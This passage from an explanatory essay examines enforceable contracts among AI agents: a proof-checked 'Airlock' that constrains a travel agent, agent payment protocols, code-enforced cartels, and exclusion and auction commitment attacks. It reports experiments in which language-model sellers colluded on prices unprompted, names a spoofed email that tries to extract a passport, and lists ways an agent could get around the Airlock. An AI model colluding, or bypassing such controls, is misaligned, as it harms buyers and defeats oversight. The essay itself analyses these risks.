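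Attestation could also show which neural network an agent is running, but not what that network will do. Ciliberto and colleagues need attestation only for the Airlock, whose code people can read and check. A short proof that a computation ran as claimed is a purely mathematical alternative to attestation. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that such proofs made a neural network about 10 to 20 times slower on an ordinary processor, even for models no larger than GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards.

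Every request to use a tool must include a proof that the action keeps to the contract. Let s be the current records, v the part of them that the agent can see, and C(s) the statement that the records satisfy every clause. Each tool has a description that lists the records s′ that using it could lead to, including partway through. The agent must prove that

for every s that matches v and satisfies C(s), every possible s′ satisfies C(s′).

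It must also prove that the description covers the request, because a request with no listed results would otherwise pass automatically. Prices and bookings may change while the Airlock checks the proof, so the proof must allow for those changes.

In the example, the agent first tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock blocks the booking. The agent asks the expert for a rating and gets a 5. When it asks again, it gets the same recorded answer. It then tries Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and books a night for 900 euros. The proof only has to show that 900 is less than 2,000 and 8 is more than 7.

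Next, the agent reads an email that appears to come from the visa office and asks for the passport. The agent tries to send the passport, but the Airlock blocks it because the address isn't the consulate's. The Airlock doesn't need to detect that the email is a trick or that the agency wanted a commission.

The agent also asks for its fee before the visa arrives, and the Airlock blocks this request too. Once the consulate has granted the visa and all the bookings are in place, the agent proves that the goal is complete and the Airlock releases the 300 euros. The family doesn't have to approve the payment, so it can't withhold the fee after receiving the service, which is how customers usually broke the catering contracts described earlier.

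The Airlock only has to check a proof that each action is allowed, which is much easier than finding one. The agent can change its plans at any time, and a separate program can write the proofs.

### What is proved and what is assumed

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold from the contract's start to its end, whatever the agent does. They also prove that the agency gets paid only if the goal is complete, and that either payment or termination begins by the deadline. The proof-checking language Lean has verified their formal results. But all these guarantees depend on assumptions about everything around the agent, and the table gives an example of how each could fail.

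| Assumption | A possible failure |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets through a false proof about the budget |
| The Airlock follows its published procedure | It checks one booking and makes another |
| The Airlock's control routine starts and ends the contract correctly | The contract starts before the 300 euros are in escrow |
| Tool descriptions cover everything that can happen | Using the booking tool also reserves an extra service |
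| Records stay true to the world | A hotel charges more than the recorded limit |
| The clauses express what the parties want | The clauses allow a flight and hotel on different dates |
| The agent has no way around the Airlock | The agent has the family's card details and pays directly |

Some of these assumptions can be proved, and the parties can reuse the evidence with any agent. Others depend on outside companies. For example, the budget is safe only if the payment provider respects the limits the Airlock sends it. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest recording who answers for each assumption and using deposits or insurance to compensate for failures. That compensation would again depend on evidence and judges.

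The wording of a record can change who gets paid. If "confirmed booking" means only that a hotel once sent a confirmation, the agency can collect its fee even after the hotel cancels. If it means the hotel is still holding the room, the Airlock needs current evidence of that.

Appointed experts have a similar weakness. The contract treats the expert's rating as the truth, so the proof shows that Hotel Aurora received an 8, not that the family will like it. A hotel could write its description to get a high rating from the model. The parties can test the expert on misleading examples beforehand and limit the evidence it receives, but the proof can still be valid when the rating is bad.

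Drafting the clauses may be the hardest part. Ciliberto and colleagues propose that AI systems translate people's wishes into formal clauses and look for outcomes that obey the clauses but defeat their purpose. They leave it to later work to test whether this succeeds and whether agents can find proofs quickly enough and without too much computation. If an agent can't find a proof, the clauses still hold, but people may not get what they wanted, such as a family trip.

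The paper covers one agent under one contract and leaves the case of several agents acting on shared resources to a second paper, so it solves only part of the prisoner's dilemma. The escrow secures the family's payment and the Airlock restricts the agency's agent, but two agents that must each respond to the other's actions would need more than the paper provides. Ciliberto and colleagues also acknowledge that an agreement can benefit its parties while harming others. They suggest that some contracts might need approval or disclosure before an Airlock will run them.

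### What agents use so far

By late 2026, agents had working systems for small payments, but escrow standards were less developed. The best-documented payment system is x402, which Coinbase launched in May 2025. When an agent requests something from a website, the server replies with a price, the agent authorises a payment in a stablecoin (a digital token pegged to a currency such as the dollar), and the server delivers. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in July that a new x402 Foundation had begun managing the protocol. Alternatives include Google's Agent Payments Protocol and the Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and Tempo. PaymentsJournal's *Industry Backed x402 Foundation Is Aimed at Agentic Commerce Gaps* describes the field as fragmented.

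Estimates of how much agents use x402 vary widely. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts x402's total since launch at about $15.0 million across 109.6 million transactions, or roughly 14 cents each. Visa adjusted its dollar figure and also contributed to the rival protocol from Stripe and Tempo. CoinDesk's *Visa, Mastercard and Ripple back x402 as agent payments average 32 cents* (2026) gives $24 million across 75 million transactions for the 30 days to mid-July. By these figures, a single month exceeded Visa's dollar total since launch, and the difference in dates and methods may not explain the gap.

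Many of these payments weren't purchases by agents. According to BIIA's *x402 Foundation Launches Under Linux Foundation With 40 Members*, much of the early volume came from speculation, including a surge in late 2025 when buyers of a novelty cryptocurrency had to make small x402 payments to obtain it.

These payment systems do little to enforce promises, because x402 doesn't hold the buyer's money in escrow while someone checks the result. At 14 cents per payment this hardly matters, since a cheated buyer loses very little and can go elsewhere. Paying in small amounts therefore limits the temptation to cheat without a deposit or a judge. An agent that pays hundreds of euros for a month's work doesn't have this protection.

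ERC-8183 is meant for larger jobs, but it was still a draft. CryptoSlate reports that none of the more secure ways to verify an agent's work has become a settled standard. There appear to be no published figures on how many jobs ERC-8183 has handled, so it is unclear how often agents use escrow with one another.

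## Price cartels enforced by code

Sellers can use the same deposits and contracts to keep prices high. Competing on price is a prisoner's dilemma for sellers, and customers benefit as long as the sellers can't escape it.

### A price war as a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose ten buyers each value a good at 10 and two more value it at 7. Two sellers with no costs each charge either 9 or 6. Every buyer wants one unit and buys from the cheaper seller, or buys nothing if the price is higher than the good is worth to them. If the prices are equal, the buyers split evenly between the sellers.

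If the two sellers both charge 9, only the ten keener buyers buy, and the sellers share 90. If both charge 6, all twelve buy, and the sellers share 72. If one charges 6 while the other charges 9, the seller charging 6 gets all twelve buyers and takes in 72.

| | Other charges 9 | Other charges 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 9** | 45, 45 | 0, 72 |
| **Charge 6** | 72, 0 | 36, 36 |

Charging 6 earns a seller more whether the other charges 9 (72 instead of 45) or 6 (36 instead of 0). Both sellers therefore charge 6 and earn 36 each, although both would prefer the 45 they would earn if both charged 9. A binding contract to charge 9 solves their problem, as payment contracts did for the agents described earlier. The next table shows who bears the cost of that contract.

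| | Both charge 6 | Both charge 9 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers | 72 | 90 | +18 |
| Ten buyers who value the good at 10 | 40 | 10 | −30 |
| Two buyers who value the good at 7 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | 114 | 100 | −14 |

Buyers lose 32 and the sellers gain 18. The difference of 14 is the value of the two units that nobody now buys, although they cost nothing to supply. The collective failure here is the signatories' cooperation, and the price war was the better outcome. The buyers would gain by paying the sellers to drop the contract, but twelve people would have to organise first.

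### Cartel contracts

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit competition, for example by fixing a price. Courts don't enforce such agreements, so cartels have to police their own members. A smart contract could do this for them by holding a deposit from each seller and confiscating it from anyone who charged less than the agreed price of 9.

Undercutting a rival who charges 9 gains a seller 72 − 45 = 27, so any deposit above 27 makes charging 9 the best response to that rival. A deposit above 36 makes charging 9 the better choice whatever the rival charges.

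This works only if the contract can identify who cheated. When sellers negotiate prices in private, a seller that loses customers may not know whether a rival undercut it or demand fell. Suppose the contract confiscates a cheat's deposit with probability 0.8 and an honest seller's with probability 0.3. To deter cheating, the deposit must then exceed 27 / (0.8 − 0.3) = 54, and each honest seller loses at least 0.3 × 54 = 16.2 on average. Each seller gains only 9 from high prices, so the cartel isn't worth joining if the confiscated money goes to someone outside it. With perfect records, a deposit just above 27 is enough, and honest sellers lose nothing.

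A shared ledger could supply better records. Cong and He (2019), in *Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts*, find that blockchains can increase or reduce competition. Smart contracts reduce the information gap between buyers and sellers, which makes it easier for new sellers to enter and can benefit consumers. But the computers that maintain a blockchain must share information to agree on what happened, and this may help sellers collude. The risk of collusion depends on whether the sellers can see that information.

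Schrepel (2019), in *Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts*, describes how a contract could record any sale that departs from the agreed price and punish the seller automatically. No member could later weaken the contract's rules. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) objects that the argument seems to assume accurate reports. A seller could report a sale at 9 and privately refund 3. If agents pay one another on the blockchain, it records the original payment but not a refund made by another route.

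Secret contracts between colluders are technically feasible. In *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017), a client pays two cloud companies to do the same calculation and compares their answers. To discourage them from agreeing on a false answer, the client takes a deposit from each as security for a correct result. The paper shows that the companies could respond by secretly signing a smart contract with each other, the "Colluder's Contract". The client can counter with a "Traitor's Contract", which gives a company a reason to inform on its partner. The researchers ran their contracts on Ethereum.

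### Pricing rules that rivals can read

Sellers may not need a contract. Suppose seller 1 publishes a program that instantly matches seller 2's price. Seller 2 can no longer earn 72 by undercutting. It earns 36 if it charges 6 and 45 if it charges 9, so it charges 9. The sellers have exchanged no promises, and seller 1 has only announced that it will match its competitor's prices, as many shops do.

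Seller 1 might change its program later, but the commitment doesn't have to be permanent. Suppose that seller 2 sets a price for two days, and that seller 1 has a probability μ of being able to replace its program before the second day. If seller 2 charges 6, it earns 36 on the first day. On the second day it earns 36 if the program is unchanged and at most 72 otherwise, so its total is at most

36 + 36(1 − μ) + 72μ = 72 + 36μ.

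If seller 2 charges 9, it earns 45 on the first day and another 45 on the second if the program is unchanged. In the worst case, a new program undercuts it and it earns nothing on the second day, so its total is at least

45 + 45(1 − μ) = 90 − 45μ.

Charging 9 is certain to be better if μ is below 2/9, or about 22%.

In *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (2016), the economist Bruno Salcedo considers firms that commit to pricing algorithms for a while, gradually discover each other's algorithms and sometimes get a chance to revise their own. He finds that, under certain conditions, such algorithms inevitably lead to collusion.

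If both sellers start with programs that always charge 6, the low price might not last. When seller 1 gets a chance to revise its program, it can switch to matching without losing profit, because both sellers still charge 6. Seller 2 now faces a program that would match its price up to 9, so at its next revision it switches to matching too and starts at 9. Neither seller can then gain by undercutting.

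Lamba and Zhuk (2026), in *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, confirm this result but show how much it depends on revisions being rare. In their calculations, which use the running example's payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, high prices are the only equilibrium outcome when sellers give the period after the next revision a weight of 0.4. At an interest rate of 5% a year, that weight means each seller revises its algorithm about once every 30 years. Sellers who revise five times a year would give that period a weight of about 0.99, which makes many outcomes possible, including competitive prices.

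Lamba and Zhuk get a stronger result for frequent revisions by assuming that each seller responds only to the other's current algorithm, not to the history of earlier ones. Both sellers then earn more than they would under competition, and at least one eventually earns roughly the monopoly profit or more. The result applies to two sellers whose algorithms react quickly and who can easily learn how the other's algorithm works. It depends heavily on the assumption about history, which excludes complicated strategies that could keep prices low. Lamba and Zhuk consider those strategies unrealistic.

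Prices can rise even if only one seller has a fast algorithm and that algorithm always undercuts. Suppose that a seller who charges p while its rival charges q sells 30 − 2p + q units, again at no cost. If they set prices at the same time, each charges 10 and earns 200. Now let one seller install a program that always charges 1 less than the other. The slower seller knows that q will be p − 1, so it expects to earn

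p(30 − 2p + p − 1) = p(29 − p).

This is highest when p is 14.5. The faster seller then charges 13.5, and their profits rise to about 210 and 236. The slower seller no longer cuts its price to win customers, because its rival would immediately undercut it. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* points out that the faster seller may look like an aggressive competitor.

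Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied hourly prices of allergy drugs at five large online retailers. Two of the retailers could change their prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

Brown and MacKay then built a model of this market in which the retailers compete without colluding. Compared with a simulated market where all five retailers set prices simultaneously, the algorithms raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and reduced consumer surplus (the value buyers get beyond what they pay) by 4%. These figures depend on the model, because nobody observed the same retailers without algorithms.

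They also considered markets in which every firm has a fast algorithm that responds to its rivals. Simple rules, which add a fixed fraction of the rival's price to a constant, could then support prices as high as a cartel's. Their model excludes strategies that reward cooperation and punish defection, so the high prices don't depend on a threatened price war. Algorithms might make ordinary cartels less stable, because a price war is a weaker punishment if firms earn good profits without a cartel.

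### Language models as sellers

Language-model agents have also tried to fix prices when nobody told them to. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, the write-up of a code repository called emergent_collusion, describes auctions in which three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds. The agents' goal was to maximise profit. They could message one another or stay silent, and their instructions didn't suggest what to write.

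Sellers proposed minimum prices, took turns winning and asked one another not to undercut. OpenAI's o3 read the records and scored how illegal each agent's conduct was on a scale up to 10. The table gives the share of games in which some of the 13 models scored 7 or more.

| Model | Games scoring 7 or more |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71% |
| o3 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36% |
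| GPT-4o | 23% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 19% |

In games where sellers couldn't message each other, a few made deals with buyers instead. One seller running on Claude Opus 4 repeatedly arranged to ask 40 while a buyer bid 64. The trade price was halfway between the ask and the bid, so the pair traded at 52. The low ask and high bid helped them get matched ahead of everyone else.

These scores mainly reflect what the agents wrote, not how much prices rose. The judge was also one of the models under test, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. The instructions may also have encouraged collusion by describing each agent as a mere "execution algorithm" and risk checks as another system's job.

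Agents don't always carry out such plans. *Colosseum* (2026) audits groups of language-model agents that are supposed to work towards a shared goal but can form coalitions, often through private channels. Most of the models it tested tended to collude when they had a secret channel. But *Colosseum* also found "collusion on paper", in which agents planned to collude but then often chose non-collusive actions.

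Agents can reach high prices without communicating. Neves and Bussmann (2026), in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, had language models run two competing firms without telling them to collude, and prices settled above the competitive level. Communication strengthened this behaviour.

High prices may only mean that the models are bad at setting prices. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether sellers would punish a rival for undercutting. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared the other seller's response with what it did in the original. For instance, if both sellers were charging 1.81 and one was forced down to 1.63, the other would fully match the cut by charging 1.63 in the next period. Even without a cartel, a seller in this market who cared only about current profit would match 29%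 to 44% of a cut.

Only one of nine language-model set-ups that priced goods without extra training, GPT-5.2, punished undercutting. It matched the cut almost exactly, though only two of its eight sessions had cartel-like prices. Several of the others seemed to follow habits that had little to do with their rival. When Tran and Yu multiplied all prices by ten, as if the market had changed currency, these models chose a different price relative to the competitive one, which a real cartel would have no reason to do. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

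Tran and Yu also trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different rivals. Against a rival that copied its last price, the model learned to keep its price at the monopoly level but didn't learn to punish undercutting. Two copies of this model earned cartel profits, although either could have earned more by undercutting the other. Against a rival that kept undercutting, the model learned to match price cuts. Two copies of that version could earn the same profits and also punish cheating, but they did so reliably in only four of nine training runs, and undercutting by up to 5% was still profitable.

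### What a binding contract adds

Many of these agents reached high prices without any way to enforce them. A contract would punish sellers that cut their prices. No published experiment appears to have given language-model sellers enforceable price contracts, so the evidence is indirect. The closest evidence comes from the traveller's dilemma described earlier, where contracts helped models keep their numbers high.

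Without an enforced contract, the sellers in the two-seller example can still threaten to charge 6 for ever after anyone undercuts, but the threat works only if they expect to meet often enough. With n sellers, undercutting gains 72 − 90/n immediately and costs the undercutter 18/n in every later round. The losses outweigh the gain only if the sellers expect at least 4(n − 1) rounds in total, counting the present one.

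| Sellers | Gain per seller from high prices | One-off gain from undercutting | Expected rounds needed without a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 27 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 42 | 8 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 54 | 16 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 63 | 36 |

With a contract, the sellers need only one round and a deposit larger than the gain from undercutting. A contract can therefore fix prices in a single tender or among sellers who will never meet again, which a threat of future price wars can't do. It can also hold a larger group together, because the deposit needed never exceeds 72 no matter how many sellers join, while the number of rounds needed without a contract keeps growing.

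Deposits can cost sellers in a large group more than they gain. If locking up money costs 5% of the deposit, each seller in a group of ten pays about 3.15 for a single round and gains only 1.8. In a group of five, each would pay 2.7 and gain 3.6. Large groups would need to spread the cost of each deposit over several rounds.

Larger markets currently give buyers some protection from collusion, though enforceable contracts could weaken it. *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, Ghaemi's survey of earlier experiments, reports that coordination is stable between two agents, sometimes breaks down among three or four, and is hard to sustain among five or more. The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), cites similar research in *AI and collusion* (2026) and says that a greater number and variety of agents can reduce the risk of collusion.

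A cartel contract doesn't bind sellers who refuse to sign it. If two sellers must charge 9, a third can charge 6 and take all twelve buyers. The members would probably add a clause that lets them charge 6 whenever anyone else does. If the members could respond instantly, the outsider would earn 24 (a third of 72) by charging 6 and 30 (a third of 90) by charging 9, so it would have a reason to charge 9 without signing anything.

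### What competition law covers

A signed contract to charge 9 is the kind of evidence competition authorities look for. A published rule to match prices may lead to the same price without giving them an agreement to prosecute.

In the United States, the Sherman Act's ban on cartels covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp explains that each requires an agreement between at least two independent parties. This requirement has long made it hard to act against small groups of sellers who keep prices high just by watching one another.

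In a hub-and-spoke cartel, competitors each make an agreement with the same intermediary and don't have to agree with each other directly. Hovenkamp gives the example of RealPage, whose software recommended rents to large landlords using their confidential data. He considers this price fixing, not just an exchange of information, because the landlords also agreed to charge the recommended rents. The Justice Department obtained a consent decree, a court-approved settlement, against RealPage. A July 2026 decree against the property manager Willow Bridge went further and restricted the exchange of pricing information itself.

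Courts disagree about when using shared pricing software amounts to an unlawful agreement. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that hotels using the same software had no such agreement. The hotels followed its recommendations most of the time but didn't have to. Hovenkamp thinks the court was wrong, and he expects that a recent amendment to California's Cartwright Act would change the result in a similar case. The amendment bans distributing a common pricing algorithm if the distributor coerces others into adopting its recommended prices. It is aimed at shared software, so it may not apply to two sellers who each write their own matching rule.

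UK law has a similar gap. The CMA describes a "predictable agent" scenario, in which firms' algorithms follow one another's prices and punish price cuts without human communication. The ban on anti-competitive agreements applies only if this conduct amounts to an agreement or a concerted practice, a looser form of coordination. But the CMA can open a market investigation and impose remedies without having to prove that the firms reached an understanding.

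Programs that read each other's code would be harder to classify. Suppose each seller independently publishes a program that charges 9 only if it can prove that the other seller's program will do so too. The sellers have signed nothing, but neither program makes much sense except as half of a deal. A court might see an offer and an acceptance, or two separate business decisions. Hovenkamp maintains that liability depends on what the people involved agreed to do, which leaves unclear whether they are liable if their agents make the deal without telling them.

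The law therefore gives sellers a reason to avoid explicit contracts when a matching rule would work almost as well. A contract helps them more in one-off sales and large groups, where matching rules are less reliable, but it is also stronger evidence against them.

*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay and Weinstein, 2022) treats high prices without collusion as a separate harm that needs its own policies. Brookings discusses two such policies: banning algorithms from using rivals' prices, and limiting how often firms can change their own prices. In the two-seller example, if one seller had to wait a week before matching a price cut, its rival would have a week of earning 72 instead of 36, which might make undercutting worthwhile again. But firms would also respond more slowly to changes in supply and demand.

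### Whether open code helps enforcers

If cartel members can verify each other's commitments, competition authorities might be able to as well. A cartel contract on a public blockchain would give them a permanent record of the agreed price, the deposits and every penalty. They could also test a seller's program directly, much as Tran and Yu did, by running it against a rival that charges 9 and then one that charges 6. They would immediately spot a program that matched the cut.

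But a commitment only has to be verifiable to the parties. The two cloud companies kept their contract secret from their client. Remote attestation could prove to each seller which pricing program the other is running without showing it to anyone else. Even on a public blockchain, a contract may name only account numbers and refer to a product by a code that outsiders don't recognise. Catalini and Tucker (2018) warn that blockchains could help firms collude and make antitrust enforcement harder.

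Authorities may therefore still need an informer. The CMA offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, and its leniency policy for firms that confess now covers the exchange of sensitive information through a shared algorithm. A cartel contract could discourage confessions by making members forfeit their deposits if they leave, but a firm facing a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover might confess anyway.

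Finding a program that matches price cuts doesn't prove that its owner broke the law, since a firm can decide to match prices on its own. Forcing every seller to publish its pricing code could help sellers keep prices high, because rivals could read the code too. In Salcedo's model and Lamba and Zhuk's, high prices depend on sellers learning how each other's algorithms work. Authorities could avoid this problem by inspecting the code confidentially.

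## Contracts that shut others out

A cartel contract raises prices for customers who didn't sign it. Exclusive contracts can do similar damage even though the customers sign them, because each buyer who signs makes things worse for the others.

### Three buyers and a rival

Suppose three buyers depend on one supplier, the incumbent. A rival could offer them a better deal, but it can cover its costs only if it serves at least two of them. If the rival enters, each buyer who is free to switch gains 10. The incumbent earns 7 from each buyer who can't switch, or 21 in total if it keeps the rival out. It therefore asks buyers to sign contracts promising not to deal with the rival, and it needs only two of them to sign.

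The incumbent can't afford this if the rival can profitably serve a single buyer. Each buyer can then get the 10 whatever the others do, so a buyer should demand at least 10 to give it up, and the incumbent earns only 7 from that buyer. The argument that buyers would demand too much goes back to Aaron Director and Edward Levi, according to Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley's *Naked Exclusion* (1991). Richard Posner and Robert Bork later concluded from it that antitrust law should ignore such contracts.

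It fails if the rival needs two buyers. Suppose the incumbent approaches the buyers in turn, and everyone can see who has signed:

1. If buyer 1 refuses, the incumbent can still pay buyers 2 and 3 10 each. That costs 20 and protects 21, so the incumbent would do it. Buyer 1 can't bring the rival in by refusing, so it signs for almost nothing.
2. If buyer 2 then refuses, the incumbent can pay buyer 3 10. This protects 14, the profit from the two buyers who haven't signed, so buyer 2 can't bring the rival in either. It also signs for almost nothing.
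3. The rival now stays out whatever buyer 3 does.

The buyers lose 30 and the incumbent gains 21. The incumbent never pays the 20, but its ability to pay makes refusal pointless.

A less profitable incumbent may have to pay one buyer. If it earned 6 per buyer, or 18 in total, it couldn't afford to pay two buyers 10 each. Buyer 1 could therefore let the rival in by refusing to sign, so it would demand 10. Once buyer 1 had signed, buyer 2 would sign for almost nothing, because if it refused, the incumbent would pay 10 to buyer 3 to protect the 12 it earns from buyers 2 and 3. The incumbent would keep 8. Exclusion fails only if the incumbent earns less than 5 per buyer.

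Having many buyers doesn't solve the problem. In an example from Rasmusen and colleagues, the incumbent must sign 90 of 100 buyers to keep a rival out. If it succeeds, each buyer loses 14 and the incumbent earns 10 per buyer. Fully compensating 90 buyers would cost 1,260, more than the 1,000 the incumbent would earn from all 100.

But suppose nine buyers have refused, so that only one more can refuse without letting the rival in. The incumbent could pay the next 66 buyers 14 each, or 924 in total. It would then need 24 of the last 25 to sign. If one of them refused, the incumbent could pay the other 24 a total of 336 to protect 340, so the last 25 would sign without payment. Exclusion is therefore profitable even after nine refusals, so the early refusals achieve nothing and every buyer signs without payment from the start. The economists Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston, who corrected the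 original paper's treatment of offers made in turn, found that exclusion can cost the incumbent nothing.

The buyers are in a stronger position if they all decide at the same time. A buyer that expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing, but one that expects the others to refuse should refuse too. The table assumes that the buyers coordinate on refusing whenever that is better for them.

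| How the incumbent makes its offers | Paid to buyers | Kept by the incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer at a time, with visible signatures | Almost 0 | 21 |
| All at once, with different offers to different buyers | 20 | 1 |
| All at once, with the same offer to everyone | The rival enters | 0 |

If the incumbent can offer buyers different amounts, it pays two of them 10 each, and the third loses 10 without compensation. It would have to pay 30 to be certain of success if all offers had to be equal.

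Experiments with people fit this pattern. In a study also called *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2009) had participants play the buyers and the incumbent. When the incumbent had to offer every buyer the same terms, letting the buyers talk to each other made exclusion less likely and the offers more generous. When it could vary the terms, it responded to the buyers' communication by trying to divide them, and exclusion was more likely than when the offers had to be equal.

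Exclusive contracts aren't always this harmful. In a reply to Segal and Whinston, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) stress that exclusion normally costs more than it earns and succeeds only under limited conditions, such as a minimum size for the rival. Gratz and Reisinger (2011), in *Can Naked Exclusion Be Procompetitive*, describe how exclusive contracts can lower the prices final consumers pay.

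### What changes when agents sign

AI agents could make the incumbent's best strategy easier to carry out. A sales team might need months to approach 100 firms one at a time, and news of the offers would spread. An agent could do it in minutes, with a separate offer for each buyer. If the signatures are on a public blockchain, each buyer can verify how many others have signed and work out that refusing is pointless.

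Hiding the signatures would weaken the incumbent. Rasmusen and colleagues point out that if buyers don't know their place in the queue or what earlier buyers did, approaching them in turn is no different from approaching them all at once. A marketplace could do something similar by requiring sellers to offer all agents the same terms and by collecting the answers together.

The outcome also depends on whether buyers can leave. Suppose a buyer could cancel its contract by paying 7, the profit the incumbent loses. When the rival appeared, all three buyers could cancel together. Each would gain 3, and the incumbent would lose nothing. A smart contract that confiscates a deposit larger than 10 would instead leave buyers worse off if they cancelled.

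The buyers' best defence is to commit before the incumbent does. All three can agree that none of them will sign an exclusive contract unless they all consent and share the payment. Signing would lose them 30 in total, and the incumbent can pay at most 21, so they would refuse any exclusive contract it could offer. Each buyer can make its pledge conditional on the others', so none risks refusing alone. Programs that cooperate after reading each other's code could make such a pact without anyone to enforce it.

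But the pact must be in force before the first offer. If the buyers are still signing it when the incumbent arrives, the incumbent can pay two of them 10 each to stay out of it and still have 1 left. If the buyers also compete with one another, the authorities might treat their pact as a cartel.

### A bidder who commits before the auction

In an auction, a contract among the buyers can deprive the seller of almost all its revenue. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) shows how a single bidder could bring this about.

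Suppose three bidders each want one of two identical items, which they value at $60, $80 and $100. They know one another's values. The two highest bids win, and the winners pay what they bid, with ties settled at random. Without contracts, the bidders with the $80 and $100 values each offer just over $60, which the third bidder won't match. The seller collects about $120.

The top bidder could now publish a smart contract before anyone bids. If both other bidders commit to bidding 1 cent, the contract will bid 2 cents for the top bidder. Otherwise it will bid just over $60 as usual. If both commit, the top bidder is certain to get an item, and the other two enter a lottery for the second one.

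The middle bidder can refuse and make a profit of $20 in the ordinary auction, or accept an even chance of an $80 item, worth $40 on average. The lowest bidder would get nothing from the ordinary auction and $30 on average from the lottery, so both accept. The table shows average payoffs, ignoring the cents.

| | Ordinary auction | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Top bidder | $40 | $100 |
| Middle bidder | $20 | $40 |
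| Lowest bidder | $0 | $30 |
| Seller | $120 | $0 |
| Total | $180 | $170 |

The bidders gain $110 and the seller loses $120. The amounts differ by $10 because the lottery sometimes gives an item to the lowest bidder instead of the middle one.

This is a buyers' cartel, but it needs no negotiation or penalties. The top bidder makes one offer, and the others accept it out of self-interest. They can't gain by secretly bidding more, because each must commit its own bid before the low bids take effect.

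The contract works only if the bidders' values are fairly close. If the lowest bidder valued an item at $30 instead of $60, the middle bidder could buy one for about $30 and make a $50 profit. The lottery would still be worth only $40, so the middle bidder would refuse the contract.

The same reasoning covers larger auctions. Suppose n bidders compete for m items, and p is the highest losing bidder's value, which sets the price in the ordinary auction. The leader guarantees k items to itself and selected others, and everyone else enters a lottery for the rest. Let h be the highest value among the bidders in the lottery. That bidder would make h − p in the auction and wins the lottery with probability (m − k)/(n − k). It accepts if

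h − p < h(m − k)/(n − k), or h/p < (n − k)/(n − m).

With 15 bidders, 10 items and only the leader guaranteed one, h must be less than 2.8 times p. If a few bidders have much higher values, the leader can guarantee them items too, instead of offering them a lottery. It can do the same for bidders who ignore the contract. Bidders who dislike risk are harder to persuade, because they prefer a sure profit to a lottery with the same average profit.

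Landis and Schwartzbach conclude that their condition almost always holds in large auctions if values are spread uniformly upward from zero and bidders outnumber items by less than 53%. This appears too strong. The i-th lowest value is then roughly proportional to i, which makes the two sides of the condition nearly equal, so a contract with any particular k works only about half the time. A leader who knows the values can improve its chances by choosing k accordingly. The contract is far more reliable when the values are close together. In the three-bidder case, it always works if all the values lie between $50 and $100.

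A leader can also harm other bidders. Suppose the values are $25, $50 and $75, and the lowest bidder publishes the first contract, threatening to bid just over $50 unless the others accept the lottery. Nobody would believe this threat without a commitment, because the bidder would be paying $50 for something worth $25 to it. If the bidder did carry out the threat, as the contract requires, the top bidder would have to pay about $50 too and would make only $25. The top bidder therefore accepts the lottery, which is worth $37.50 to it, although it would have made $50 in an auction without contracts.

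The contract works under all three auction rules that Landis and Schwartzbach examine when values are close enough. Under the first, which is the rule used so far, winners pay their own bids. Under the second, every winner pays the highest losing bid, which leads to the same price and incentives. Under the third, Ethereum's fee rule, users pay a base fee, which the network destroys, and an optional tip to the block producer. The contract eliminates most of these tips.

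Landis and Schwartzbach suggest considering lotteries for blockchains when users' values are similar. Bidders can't attack a lottery, but the seller earns no money from it. A minimum price would protect an ordinary seller better. If each winner in the first example had to pay at least $50, the lottery would be worth only $15 to the middle bidder, who would refuse it because they would make $20 in the auction.

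The analysis builds on a model by Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach in which players take turns deploying smart contracts before the game begins. Each contract acts for its player and can depend on the contracts that later players deploy. According to *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023), there is probably no practical way to find the equilibrium of such a game in general, although it is easy when there are only two players and each can see the other's moves. A designer may therefore be unable to check whether a complicated market is safe from outside contracts.

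Similar rules can differ greatly in how well they resist such contracts. The same paper compares two published smart contracts for buying goods online. With one, the seller can use an additional contract to force the buyer to reject an item that has already arrived, so the buyer loses its deposit. The other does much the same job but resists the attack.

### Alliances against a third player

The bidders' contract is a theoretical result, but in one experiment, learning agents used contracts to shut out a competitor. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) studies games in which one player's gain is always another's loss. With three players, two can gain by working together at the third's expense, but each may be tempted to betray its ally.

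To see how common this is, the researchers generated 1,000 simple three-player games at random. They fixed one player's strategy in various ways and checked whether the other two then faced a situation like the prisoner's dilemma. This happened in 54% of the games.

They then trained small neural networks on a game called Gifting. Three players start with five chips each, all of the player's own colour. On each turn, a player must give one of these chips to another player or throw it away. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins a prize of 1, and players who tie for first share it.

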